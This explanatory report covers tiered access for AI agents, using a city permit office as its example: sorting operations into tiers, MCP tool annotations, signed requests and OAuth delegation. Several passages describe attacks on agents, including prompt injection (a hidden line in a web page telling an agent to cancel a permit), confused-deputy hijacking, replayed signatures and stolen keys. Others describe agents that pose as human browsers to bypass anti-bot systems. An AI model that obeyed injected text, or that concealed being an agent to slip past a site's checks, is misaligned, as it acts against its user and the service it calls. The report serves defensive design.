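# Tiered access for AI agents: public reads, authenticated reads and state-changing operations

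## What does tiered access for AI agents mean?

Tiered access for AI agents means that an organisation sorts the operations it offers online into groups, or tiers, and decides in advance which agents may use each tier. This determines which agents may read what, and which may make changes. An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools or a web browser. Companies and public bodies run their own agents, but they also receive requests from agents that customers and citizens use. The receiving organisation did not build these outside agents, cannot inspect them and may not even recognise them as software.

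Suppose a city permit office gets three requests from the AI agent of a resident who is about to sell her car. The agent asks for the city's parking rules, then for the resident's own permit to check when it expires, and finally asks the office to cancel the permit.

Fetching the parking rules is a public read, an operation that returns information open to anyone and changes nothing of consequence. The office already publishes the rules, so it has little reason to care who is asking. StateScoop reports a real example in Boston, where the city runs a server that lets agents query its open data, including building permits and trash schedules.

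Fetching the resident's permit is an authenticated read, which returns non-public information only after the office checks the caller's identity and permission. The permit record contains her name, address and number plate, and the office cannot undo the disclosure if it sends the record to the wrong agent.

Cancelling the permit is a state-changing operation, meaning one that alters records, money, bookings, permissions or obligations. If the agent switches her reminders from post to email by mistake, she can switch them back. But a mistaken cancellation may lead to fines for parking outside her own house, and in a district with a waiting list she may not get the permit back at all. A consequential operation is a state-changing operation that is hard to undo or that legally or financially binds someone.

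A single task can take an agent through several access tiers without the user noticing. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, described asking an agent whether his house's council tax band was fair compared with his neighbours'. The agent replied that his band was higher than all of theirs and suggested next steps, and he stopped it there. He guessed that, if allowed to continue, it would have queried the government's energy certificate API for floor areas, measured extensions from Ordnance Survey data, downloaded Land Registry price data, and then written and submitted an appeal to the Valuation Office Agency, all for about 12p. The steps before the appeal would only have read data, most of it public, but submitting the appeal would have started an official process in his name.

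### How an agent's request reaches a service

A language model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are operations that the software around the model lets it call. A tool usually relies on an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. The permit office's API might include one request that returns a permit and another that cancels it. If a service has no API for outsiders, an agent can use a web browser and click through the same pages as a person. The Burnes Center at Northeastern University describes the current default as improvisation, with agents scraping pages and guessing.

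The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which a service offers its operations to AI agents as callable tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Each tool has a unique name and a description of the inputs it takes. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model chooses which tool to call and when. Santi Garces, Boston's chief information officer, told Rodriguez Alvarez (2026, *How one big city is letting AI agents in*) that a city could use MCP to let an assistant retrieve transit updates or submit a service request. These two operations belong to different tiers, and the city has to decide who may use each.

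Before a request takes effect, a service checks who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may do what it is asking to do (authorisation). The permit office may know which agent is asking, and for whom, and still refuse to cancel the permit. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) separate authorisation from the availability of a tool, since an agent may be able to call an operation that nobody has allowed it to perform. They also stress that permission for one step does not carry over to the next, so an agent with access to a document does not necessarily have the right to send it to somebody else.

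An agent usually proves its authorisation with an access token, a string of characters sent with each request. The token's scope is the list of operations it permits. A token for the resident's agent might let it read the permit but not cancel it. The scope should follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the agency's American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the bad example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. OpenFGA's *Authorization for Agents*, the documentation of a permissions system, describes a very strict version of the principle, in which agents start with no permissions and receive a narrow grant for each task, with an expiry time if needed.

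A scope shows what the token allows. It does not show that the resident wanted her permit cancelled. For that the office needs a mandate: checkable evidence that a person authorised an agent to do a particular thing. A mandate has limits too. Liivak (2026), in *The infrastructure that makes agent-compatible public services possible*, points out that an agent with a valid mandate and the right credentials can still apply for a benefit that its user is not eligible for, because the eligibility rules are unclear, or put made-up data into a form because the form demands a value that the agent does not have. (Liivak works for Nortal, a technology firm, and his remedy is better machine-readable descriptions of services.)

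Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In a post on how to label tools, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain that it works because language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event. Suppose the resident's agent reads a page about selling cars that contains a hidden line telling agents to cancel the reader's parking permit. If the agent complies, the office receives a request from the right agent, with a valid token, on behalf of the right person, even though she never asked for it.

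An organisation's own agents have the same weakness. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a related pattern, the "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged agent to do what they could not do directly. In its example, an attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's broad access to modify contracts and approve payments.

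### Who controls the agent

The permit office can sort agents by who controls them. The assistant on the office's own website is an organisation-controlled agent if it passes the tests below. All other agents are outside agents, which fall into three classes.

A contracted partner's agent belongs to a firm that has an agreement with the office, such as the company that runs the city's car parks. A user's agent acts for a customer or citizen who chooses to use it, as the resident's does. Ad Hoc's *Designing for delegation* (2025) compares using such an agent to hiring a permit expeditor, a person who takes applications through city hall for a client. An agent is unidentified if the office can't reliably tell whose it is, or even that it is an agent. The blog DemocracySpot predicts that if public bodies ignore or ban agents, more of them will be unidentified, because private firms will work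 in a legal grey zone with software that poses as the applicant. An agent's class depends on what the office can find out as well as on what the agent is. If the resident's agent logs in through a browser with her password, the office can't tell that the user isn't the resident herself.

Control has to mean more than a city logo on the chat window. An organisation controls an agent when it can itself

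- choose the model, and decide when to change it;
- set the instructions that the model works under and the tools that it can call;
- test the agent before release, and again after a change;
- read the logs of what the agent did;
- stop the agent, in the middle of a task if necessary;
- answer for the agent, which means accepting legal responsibility for what it does.

Much of this list matches what the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for any organisation that runs agents. They call for sandbox trials before production, thorough logs, live monitoring with a way to interrupt the agent, rollback to an earlier version, and policies that define who is legally accountable. These measures don't make an agent predictable, and the same agencies warn that it may take different actions on prompts that look identical. An organisation with this kind of control can notice and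 correct a fault, but not necessarily prevent it.

Control is also separate from where an agent works. Suomi.fi's *Manage the risks posed by AI agents*, the Finnish government's advice to service developers, distinguishes agents that stay inside the organisation's closed environment from those that deal with outside services, materials and other organisations' agents. It rates the risks of the closed arrangement as very low. A permit-office assistant that reads residents' emails may pass every test of control and still take in text from strangers.

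An agent is harder to classify when the organisation configures it but a vendor hosts and updates it. Suppose the permit office writes the instructions and picks the tools, while the vendor runs the model and keeps the logs on its own servers. The vendor may switch to a newer model overnight, and the office's test results would then no longer apply to the agent in use. It makes more sense to take each test of "is this our agent?" separately and ask which failures a contract can fix than to give a single yes or no. The office can insist on full logs and on either a fixed model version or notice of changes with time to retest. Stopping the agent is the easiest test to meet because, whatever the vendor does, the office can cut off the agent's credentials at its own gateway (the component between agents and the office's systems that checks every request against policy). The office can also accept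 responsibility towards the resident, whether or not it later recovers anything from the vendor.

The hosted agent can count as organisation-controlled only if the contract includes those terms. Otherwise it is a contracted partner's agent under the city's name, and it belongs with the outside agents. Even under a good contract, the vendor receives the resident's record when the office's hosted assistant looks up her permit. Zhou and Zhang observe that using a hosted service transfers the inputs to that service, and that this transfer needs its own permission.

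### Agents deployed by a government and onto it

An undated essay on Apolitical, a platform for public servants, distinguishes agents deployed by the government from agents deployed onto it. A government that deploys its own agent procures and hosts it, controls the data flows and is accountable for it. Its main worry is still lock-in to the firms that supply the model and the software that coordinates it.

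When citizens use their own agents to deal with a government, the usual controls of public purchasing do not apply. The government is not buying the agent, so it cannot set specifications or rely on a service agreement for a remedy if the agent performs badly. It also cannot test the agent before release, because the agent is already acting when the government first encounters it. The essay adds that the government cannot choose the model, see the prompt, audit the reasoning or tell whether the citizen intended what the agent submitted in their name.

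That fails nearly all the tests of control. The government still controls its own side, where it can log or refuse the requests that reach it. It also pays to serve traffic it never planned for. The engineers who set rate limits (caps on how many requests a caller may send) therefore end up deciding who gets served. According to the essay, it would be better to make that decision through regulation.

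A contracted partner's agent fits neither description well, because the city did not deploy it but has an agreement it can enforce. Apolitical's essay describes another emerging middle ground, in which citizens use their own tools but log in through a government identity system, or governments admit only certified outside agents through controlled gateways.

So far, people still submit most of the AI-assisted requests that governments have noticed. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable secondary sources attributed to AI. In 87% of them, language models helped people produce legally sophisticated text cheaply, and in almost all of them people did the rest of the process by hand. The researchers found no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites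 by themselves. They caution that a short structured form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in, so officials may be missing some agent submissions.

The RADAR study, which The Living Library summarises, tested whether autonomous agents could find real government services in 166 countries and get far enough to file a request. According to the Apolitical essay, in every country AI systems were better at describing public services than agents were at reaching them.

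### The policy

The policy at issue combines the tiers with the classes of agent in three rules:

1. Any agent, identified or not, may perform public reads.
2. An outside agent may perform an authenticated read once the organisation has checked which agent is calling, whom it represents, and whether that person permits it.
3. Only organisation-controlled agents may perform state-changing operations.

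In the strict version of the third rule, an outside agent may never change anything, however well the organisation can identify it and whatever the resident has signed. In the weaker version, an outside agent may perform a state-changing operation with special permission, meaning that the organisation has approved that agent for that kind of operation and the person it acts for has given it a mandate. For example, the car-park company's agent might have standing approval to extend parking sessions for drivers who ask it to, while the resident's agent might get one-time permission to cancel one permit.

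Both versions restrict only agents. The resident can still cancel the permit herself on the office's website, and her agent can find the form and draft the answers for her to submit.

The strict version also has to cover changes that an outside agent makes indirectly. If the resident's agent can tell the office's assistant to cancel the permit, and the assistant does so, the outside agent has still changed the record, which the third rule was meant to prevent. An office that adopts the strict version must therefore have its assistant get the instruction, or at least a confirmation, from the resident in person.

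## How are operations sorted into tiers?

The web already has a way to separate requests that read from requests that change something. Every request sent over HTTP, the web's protocol, starts with a method, a word such as GET or DELETE that names the kind of action requested. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for these methods, defines two properties a method can have.

An HTTP method is safe if the client (the program sending the request) neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET, which fetches a page or a record, is safe. A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once. Every safe method is also idempotent, because its intended effect is no change, however many times the request is sent. PUT, which replaces a record with a new version, and DELETE, which removes one, are idempotent but not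 safe. POST, which sends data for the server to process by its own rules, is neither.

Software can use these properties to decide what it may do without asking a person. A search engine's crawler can GET every link it finds without risking harm. If the resident's agent uses PUT to correct her phone number and the connection drops, it can send the request again. If it uses POST to pay a fee, a second attempt might pay twice. Under the standard, clients should therefore not retry automatically unless they know a repeat is harmless or the first request never took effect. Fielding also notes that distinguishing safe from unsafe methods lets a browser restrict automated use of the unsafe ones while it handles untrusted content. The same precaution is sensible for an agent reading a stranger's web page.

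### Why the method does not settle the tier

The HTTP method doesn't separate public reads from authenticated ones, because GET can fetch a city's parking rules, a resident's permit or a file of every permit in the city. Idempotence is no guide to harm either. DELETE is idempotent because sending the request twice has the same effect as sending it once, but deleting a permit may still be permanent.

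The method can also be wrong, because it describes what the client is asking for, while the service's developers decide what the code does. Fielding's example is web-editing software that puts actions into page addresses, such as "page?do=delete". A program that fetches every link to build a search index would delete those pages. The standard makes the owner of the service responsible for blocking such actions when the request uses a safe method, and it does not hold the client accountable for changes it didn't request. The permit office would make this mistake if it emailed residents a cancellation link that worked with a single GET. A gateway that limited outside agents to GET would let that cancellation through.

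Gateways can't always distinguish reads from state-changing operations. A GET request carries its search terms in the web address, where they run into length limits and leak into access logs (InfoQ, 2026). Developers can send a long search by POST instead, but then any gateway handling the request has to assume that it changes something. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026). It defines a method that carries its content as POST does but is safe and idempotent. Once services adopt QUERY, it will help gateways recognise complicated searches, though it won't show whether the results are public.

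### Five questions to ask about an operation

The office can sort its operations more reliably by their effects. For each one it asks:

1. Does it disclose non-public data?
2. Does it change a record?
3. Can the office undo the change, and at what cost?
4. Does it legally or financially bind anyone, or harm a third party?
5. Does it use up something scarce, such as appointments or staff time?

An operation is a public read, an authenticated read or a state-changing operation depending on what it discloses and whether it changes anything. Whether a change is consequential depends on how hard it is to undo and whether it binds anyone. If an operation uses up something scarce, the office should also cap how much any one person's agents can take.

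The office should choose an operation's tier based on the worst request the operation accepts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that manage server clusters, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program are running. Raising the number is usually routine, but setting it to zero shuts the program down, and a rule based only on the command's name would treat both requests the same way. A permit-office operation called "update account" has the same problem if it can change either the reminder setting or the bank account. The office could split the operation in two, or have its gateway check which field the request would change.

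Tools that do several things in one call are hard to sort for a similar reason. Salesforce's *General Best Practices*, written for developers who connect agents to the company's business software, advises against a tool that creates a sales lead, scores it and assigns it to a salesperson all at once, because the agent can't intervene between stages. Bundling also puts the whole tool in the tier of its riskiest stage. But the guidance also warns against splitting tools too finely, because a flat list of tiny tools doesn't show the agent which order to call them in.

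Here is how the questions sort ten of the permit office's operations:

| Operation | Discloses non-public data? | Changes a record? | Cost of undoing it | Binds anyone or harms a third party? | Uses up something scarce? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the parking rules | No | No | Nothing to undo | No | No | Public read |
| See which appointments are free | No | No | Nothing to undo | No | No | Public read |
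| Read the resident's own permit | Yes | No | A leak is permanent | No | No | Authenticated read |
| Export all permit records | Yes, everyone's | No | A leak is permanent | Yes, if it leaks | Server capacity | Authenticated read, closed to outside agents |
| Save a draft application | No | Yes | Almost none | No | No | State-changing |
| Hold an appointment for 15 minutes | No | Yes | None, as the hold expires | Keeps others out | Yes | State-changing, with a cap |
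| Switch reminders from post to email | No | Yes | Low | No | No | State-changing |
| Submit a renewal and pay the fee | No | Yes | Moderate, as it needs a refund | Yes, the resident pays | No | Consequential |
| Cancel a permit | No | Yes | High if there is a waiting list | Yes, it ends her right to park | Perhaps a place in the district | Consequential |
| Change the bank account for refunds | No | Yes | Low before the next refund, high after it | Yes, her money may go to a stranger | No | Consequential |

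Holding one appointment is harmless, but an agent that holds many can keep other people from booking. Suppose the office offers 40 appointments tomorrow and each hold lasts 15 minutes. An agent could block the whole day without booking anything by renewing all 40 holds four times an hour. That takes 160 requests an hour, or fewer than three a minute, which an ordinary rate limit might not catch. A cap of one hold per resident would work better, but only if the office knows whom each agent represents.

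A draft application has no legal effect, but saving it on the office's server creates a record. The strict version of the third rule, read literally, forbids outside agents from saving drafts there. The office can either make an exception for drafts or leave the agent to keep the draft on the resident's device until she submits it.

The export is technically an authenticated read. The second rule already keeps it from outside agents, because the resident can consent to the disclosure of her own record but not her neighbours'. The three rules don't stop the office's own assistant from running the export, but it doesn't need that access if it only answers questions about one resident at a time.

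Staff can correct a wrong bank account in seconds, but they may not be able to recover a refund that went out in the meantime. The cost of undoing the change therefore depends on how soon someone notices. The office could wait ten days before it pays into a new account, and send a notice to the resident's old contact details. It could delay cancellations in the same way. Such changes to the procedure can move an operation into a lower tier without making any agent more reliable. (The five questions leave out how often agents make mistakes, which the office needs to know before it can estimate its expected losses.)

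### Some reads do more damage than some writes

The tiers run from public reads up to state-changing operations, but the table shows that risk does not always rise in that order. A leaked export exposes the home address of every permit holder and cannot be undone, whereas a mistaken switch to email reminders takes the resident a minute to fix.

Harm from disclosure and harm from alteration are better rated on two separate scales. One operation is clearly riskier than another only if it is at least as high on both scales and higher on at least one. Cancelling a permit is high on alteration and low on disclosure, while exporting the whole register is the reverse, so neither is clearly riskier. An agent that the office trusts to cancel permits should therefore not automatically get access to the whole register.

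A read can also give an agent the means to write. Podala Narasimha's design gives agents read-only access by default but excludes secrets such as passwords and keys, because anyone who can read a key can act with it. The tools hold the keys and never show them to the agent. The agent may propose changes to a live system without asking anyone, so the design restricts reading secrets more tightly than it restricts one kind of write.

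Some writes cause harm by disclosing information. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a prototype that controls what a company's agents may read and do, and tests it against five attack scenarios. Ordinary role-based permissions, which let an agent do whatever its user's job allows, blocked four of them. They missed an agent that emailed confidential prices, because people in that role may send email. The prototype blocked this attack too, because it requires separate approval before an agent sends such an email. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single scenario and synthetic data that Mouzouni designed.

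The same experiments show that tight control over actions does little to stop reads from leaking information. Across 200 queries, a simple filter on document permissions leaked nothing from one department to another. The full system produced 307 such leaks, and 161 when a language model helped route the queries. Mouzouni attributes the difference to a feature that lets departments share information through an intermediary. Permitted calls can also do harm in combination, and sorting operations individually will not reveal this.

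### Observe, propose and act

Other schemes sort operations by how closely a person must be involved. Podala Narasimha divides an agent's tools into three groups: "observe" tools only read, "propose" tools prepare a change for a person to review, and "act" tools make the change directly. For the permit office, reading the permit would be observing, filling in the cancellation form for someone else to submit would be proposing, and cancelling the permit would be acting.

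Agents may observe and propose changes without asking anyone, even on live systems. An agent can also act freely on a development system, but it must notify someone when it acts on a rehearsal copy and needs approval to act on the live system. Deletion needs approval even in development, and an agent cannot delete anything directly on the live system. The error message includes an instruction to open a pull request instead, which is a proposed change to the configuration files that a person has to accept before it takes effect. Podala Narasimha recommends pairing every "act" tool with a "propose" tool, so that most changes pass through a process with review, a history and a way to undo them.

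Mouzouni's scheme starts from a rule about the agent and its user. If *P*ᵤ is the set of operations that a user may perform and *P*ₐ is the set that the user's agent may perform, then *P*ₐ ⊂ *P*ᵤ, and the two sets are never equal. There must always be something that the person can do and the agent cannot. Operations then fall into four groups:

- **Autonomous:** the agent acts freely, for example when it reads company information or drafts a document.
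- **Soft approval:** the user confirms in the agent's own window, for example before it sends an internal message.
- **Strong approval:** the user confirms through a separate channel that the agent can neither read nor write to, with a fingerprint or a one-time code, for example before a contract is signed.
- **Excluded:** the agent may not even make the request. Mouzouni's example is dismissing an employee.

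Write operations can fall into different tiers. In a sample configuration for a sales department, the agent may update the list of pending deals without approval. It needs soft approval to edit most other records and strong approval to edit a contract, and it may never commit the company to a price.

An agent under an exclusion cannot even ask a person to perform the operation, whereas an agent that is only barred from deleting something can still ask a person to delete it. Exclusion makes sense where the approval step is a weak point. A manager who handles dozens of requests a day might approve a dismissal with a careless tap, and Podala Narasimha acknowledges that approval fatigue is a drawback of this kind of control. If the agent may not ask, the manager has to start a dismissal deliberately.

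The two schemes treat a draft awaiting approval similarly. Podala Narasimha counts it as a proposal, which the agent may make automatically because a person will review it. Mouzouni groups drafting with reading and asks for approval only when the agent wants to send or sign the result. Both schemes are more permissive than the strict version of the third rule, which depends on whether the draft creates a record at the office. Both were designed for a company's own agents, so a service that applies them to outside agents has to decide who reviews the drafts.

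The resident is the natural reviewer for a permit cancellation, because she knows whether she wants to give up her permit. Having office staff review the drafts takes staff time, and an agent can write drafts much faster than people can read them. Podala Narasimha accepts that an agent under an attacker's influence can still propose subtly harmful changes, and that only the quality of the review will then stop them. The paper reports no measurements of how often reviewers would catch such changes.

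### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol has its own labels for what a tool does. The developers of a server, the program that offers the tools, can attach four true-or-false annotations to each tool. The client, which here is the software that runs the agent, can use them to decide when to involve the user. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol give these meanings, defaults and examples:

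| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy something and not just add to it | True | Warn the user first if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with systems or people outside a closed domain | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

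By default, a tool with no labels is treated as the riskiest kind. Salesforce therefore warns developers that if they leave readOnlyHint off a simple query tool, users will get needless "are you sure?" prompts.

The annotations cover only some of the five questions. readOnlyHint and idempotentHint closely match the safe and idempotent properties of HTTP methods, and destructiveHint partly covers how hard a change is to undo. None of the four annotations indicates whether a tool discloses private data, commits anyone to an obligation or uses up something scarce. An honest developer would mark the export of all permit records as read-only, and a client that approves read-only tools automatically would then run it without asking. Submitting a renewal only adds a record, so an honest developer could mark it as non-destructive even though the resident has to pay. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly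 drafted a proposal for further annotations about trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while using the protocol in production.

Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a server they trust. Nothing forces a label to match what the code does, so a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. While the annotations were under discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers advise enforcing any safety guarantee in the authorisation system or in the software that runs the tools.

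The annotations date from the March 2025 revision. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, replaced the November 2025 revision. The changes highlighted on the Model Context Protocol blog include a stateless core, in which each request carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, and stronger authorisation, but no new annotations. According to the charter of the Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations, the existing set consists of the same four hints, and there are six proposals to change them.

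The specification's warning protects clients from dishonest servers. The permit office can make sure its own labels are accurate, but it can't know whether an outside agent's software will follow them. Salesforce cautions that not all clients read or respect the annotations. If the office marks its cancellation tool as destructive, a well-built client will ask the resident before calling it, but a careless client will call it anyway, and the office then has to refuse the request itself.

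## How can a service tell which agent is calling, and for whom?

Before the permit office acts on a request from an outside agent, it may want to know four things:

- which operator (the company or person that runs the agent) sent the request;
- which person the agent acts for;
- what that person authorised;
- whether the agent is behaving as that person intends.

Each of these needs its own evidence. A digital signature, for example, can show that a request came from a particular company's agent without revealing who is using the agent. The office needs none of the four for public reads, although knowing the operator helps it limit heavy traffic.

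### User-agent strings and IP addresses

Websites have long recognised automated traffic by the user-agent string and IP address of each request. The user-agent string is text in which the client names its software, such as a version of Chrome. The IP address is the network address the request comes from.

The client writes its own user-agent string, so anyone can copy another agent's. Honest agents may also have a reason to send an uninformative string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that an agent driving a Chromium browser may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even if its operator also wants the site to recognise it.

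An IP address is harder to fake, but it often identifies the wrong party. Many agents run on rented cloud servers. The cloud platform publishes the servers' addresses as its own, and the agent's operator publishes some of them again. Little connects either list to the firm renting the machines. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. If the resident's agent runs on her laptop, its requests come from the same address as her own.

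An operator could also agree on a secret with each website and send it with every request. Meunier and Major consider this workable only for a few selected partners. An agent that may visit any site can't arrange a secret with every one, and the secret becomes harder to replace as more sites hold it.

### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. For only seven agents had developers published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six agents used Chrome-like user-agent strings and residential or local IP addresses, which made their traffic look like a person's. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

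The researchers found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI. Makers of business platforms generally leave disclosure to the companies that deploy the agents. Sixteen agents had no clear statement about how they treat websites, including whether they respect robots.txt, the file in which a site lists pages that crawlers should avoid. Browser Use even markets its agent as able to bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

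These counts are based on documents. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and the developers of only four gave substantive comments on the draft entries. An agent with no published policy may still identify itself. The counts also give each product equal weight, so they don't show what share of the permit office's traffic would be identifiable. More developers may have adopted signatures since. Still, an office that had set up its second rule at the end of 2025 would have had no reliable way to recognise most of these products.

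### A signed request under Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing automated requests using public-key cryptography. An agent's operator signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures but not create them. A website can therefore verify an agent it has never dealt with, without sharing a secret with its operator.

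The Internet Engineering Task Force's working group on the subject issued its first draft on 1 September 2026, replacing an individual draft. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, wrote it. Its details may still change.

Suppose the resident's agent wants to fetch the parking rules. Its software puts together a short text that contains the name of the office's website, the web address where the operator publishes its keys, the times at which the signature was created and will expire, an identifier for the key, and the tag "web-bot-auth". It signs this text with the private key and adds three headers (labelled lines that accompany a web request):

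| Header | Contents |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address that leads to the operator's public keys |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts, the creation and expiry times, the key's identifier and the tag |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The office then checks the request as follows:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent header. Unless it already has the operator's keys, it fetches them over an encrypted connection, normally from a fixed location on the operator's domain.
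2. It picks the key whose identifier matches the one in Signature-Input.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against that text.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

At the first step, the office has to look up each key by both its identifier and the address where it was published. If it searched by identifier alone, an attacker could publish a key at one address and sign requests that named a respected operator's address. The office would find the attacker's key in its store, accept the signature and attribute the request to the respected operator. The operator could do nothing about it, because the office would never fetch the operator's list of keys.

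Meunier and Major recommend that software distinguish three results. A request is verified if its signature is valid, invalid if the signature fails the check, and unverified if the office can't tell, for example because the operator's key server is down. The lack of a signature isn't evidence about the sender, who may be a person, an honest agent or a dishonest one.

### Replay and stolen keys

An attacker who gets hold of a signed request can send it again, which is called a replay. The damage depends on which parts of the request the signature covers. The draft requires it to cover only the website's name or the full address of the page. A signature over the name alone is valid for any method, page or content on that site until it expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. If the agent signs its request for the parking rules this way at nine in the morning, with a 24-hour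 lifetime, someone who copies the headers could attach them to a cancellation request until nine the next day. The signature would pass, but the attacker would still need to show the resident's permission.

An agent can prevent this by also signing the method and the page's path. Neither covers the body of the request, which holds a form's answers. To protect the body, the agent must add a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the content, and sign that too. The draft leaves the digest optional because most automated requests are simple GETs.

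A short lifetime leaves less time to replay a request but does not prevent replays. To prevent them, the permit office can ask for a nonce, a value that the agent uses in only one signature, and reject any request that repeats one. It must check and record each nonce in a single step, or two copies that arrive together might both be accepted. The draft does not require nonces, but a service may refuse a request and ask for a new signature that includes one. The office could accept minimal signatures for public reads and require a signed method, path, digest and nonce for anything that changes a record.

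Stolen keys are a harder problem, because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only remove the key from its published list, and each website keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of that list. The sample list in the draft lets websites keep a copy for one day (86,400 seconds). If a thief takes the key just after a website refreshes its copy, the website may accept the thief's signatures for almost 24 hours, even if the operator removes the key at once.

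### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not establish who controls that address, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator that the office has blocked can set up a new address and sign from there. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. Signatures are therefore much better for admitting known operators than for keeping out bad ones.

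The protocol also doesn't identify the user. Meunier and Major advise against using a separate key for each person, because websites could use it to track them. All of a large operator's customers may therefore share one identifier. If so, the permit office could limit the operator's total traffic but couldn't enforce its cap of one appointment hold per resident.

Some agents use a browser that a different company runs in the cloud. The agent and the browser can both sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. This shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

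### Visa's tags for browsing and paying

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adapts Web Bot Auth to online shopping. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes it as a way for merchants to recognise agents that Visa has approved. The agent signs its request, and the merchant rebuilds the signed text and uses the agent's public key to check the signature. Visa adds a register of approved agents. Agents have to register, and Visa hosts the directory of their keys, according to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*. They were writing for Cloudflare, which worked with Visa on the protocol and checks the signatures for merchants. Mastercard's Agent Pay has a similar design.

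The protocol also replaces the general tag with "agent-browser-auth" when an agent is looking at products or prices, and with "agent-payer-auth" when it is making a purchase. A merchant can accept the browsing tag on its catalogue pages and require the payment tag at checkout. Unlike Web Bot Auth, the protocol requires a nonce, and Cloudflare rejects a request if it has recently seen the same nonce. Lohe and Allen's sample request still carries the general "web-bot-auth" tag, so it would fail their own check for one of the two new tags.

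The protocol's division between browsing and paying resembles the boundary between reading and consequential operations, but it is much coarser. Cancelling a permit without a refund is neither browsing nor paying, and viewing a product page belongs in a different tier from viewing a customer's past orders, though both are browsing. A service that used the protocol for more than shopping would need more tags or another source of permissions.

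Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the guide to the company's sample code, makes the broader claim that a merchant can verify from the signature that the agent is legitimate and "has the user's permission to act". It lists three questions for a merchant: whether the agent is recognised, whether it acts for a specific authenticated user, and whether it carries that user's valid instructions to buy.

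The signature and the register show which agent is calling. To help identify the shopper, the agent can pass on details that she has agreed to share, such as an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to her payment account. Visa said when it launched the protocol in October 2025 that sending payment data is optional. The tag is much weaker evidence of the shopper's instructions, because the agent chooses it and signs it with its operator's key. A hijacked agent that tags a purchase as a payment has used the correct tag, even though nobody asked for the purchase. The merchant is relying on Visa to have approved trustworthy agents and on the agent to have understood its user.

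### Delegated access with OAuth

To read the resident's permit, the agent needs her permission as well as its own identity. She would usually grant that permission through OAuth, a family of standards for giving a program limited access to an account. The agent sends her to an authorisation server, which the office or a separate identity provider may run. She logs in there, sees which permissions the agent is requesting and approves or refuses them. If she approves, the server issues the agent an access token. As WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) points out, the agent never holds her password.

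A token can name both the resident and her agent. The resident is the subject, whose authority the request relies on, and the agent is the actor, which uses that authority. OAuth's Token Exchange standard provides a separate field for the actor. If the office records only the subject, its log will show that the resident read or cancelled her permit even when her agent did it, and nobody will be able to tell their actions apart after a dispute.

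A token stops working at its expiry time, and the resident can revoke it earlier through the authorisation server. But some services check a token only by its signature and expiry time, without contacting that server. If she revokes a one-hour token after ten minutes, such a service will go on accepting it for another 50. The office can avoid this by having its gateway ask the authorisation server about each token, at the cost of an extra request, or by issuing tokens that last only a few minutes. (Revocation is harder still when the agent is in the middle of a task.)

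Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A valid token shows that the authorisation server granted access to a certain client, but a thief could be using it. The service can reduce this risk by also requiring a signed request and checking that the signature and the token belong to the same agent.

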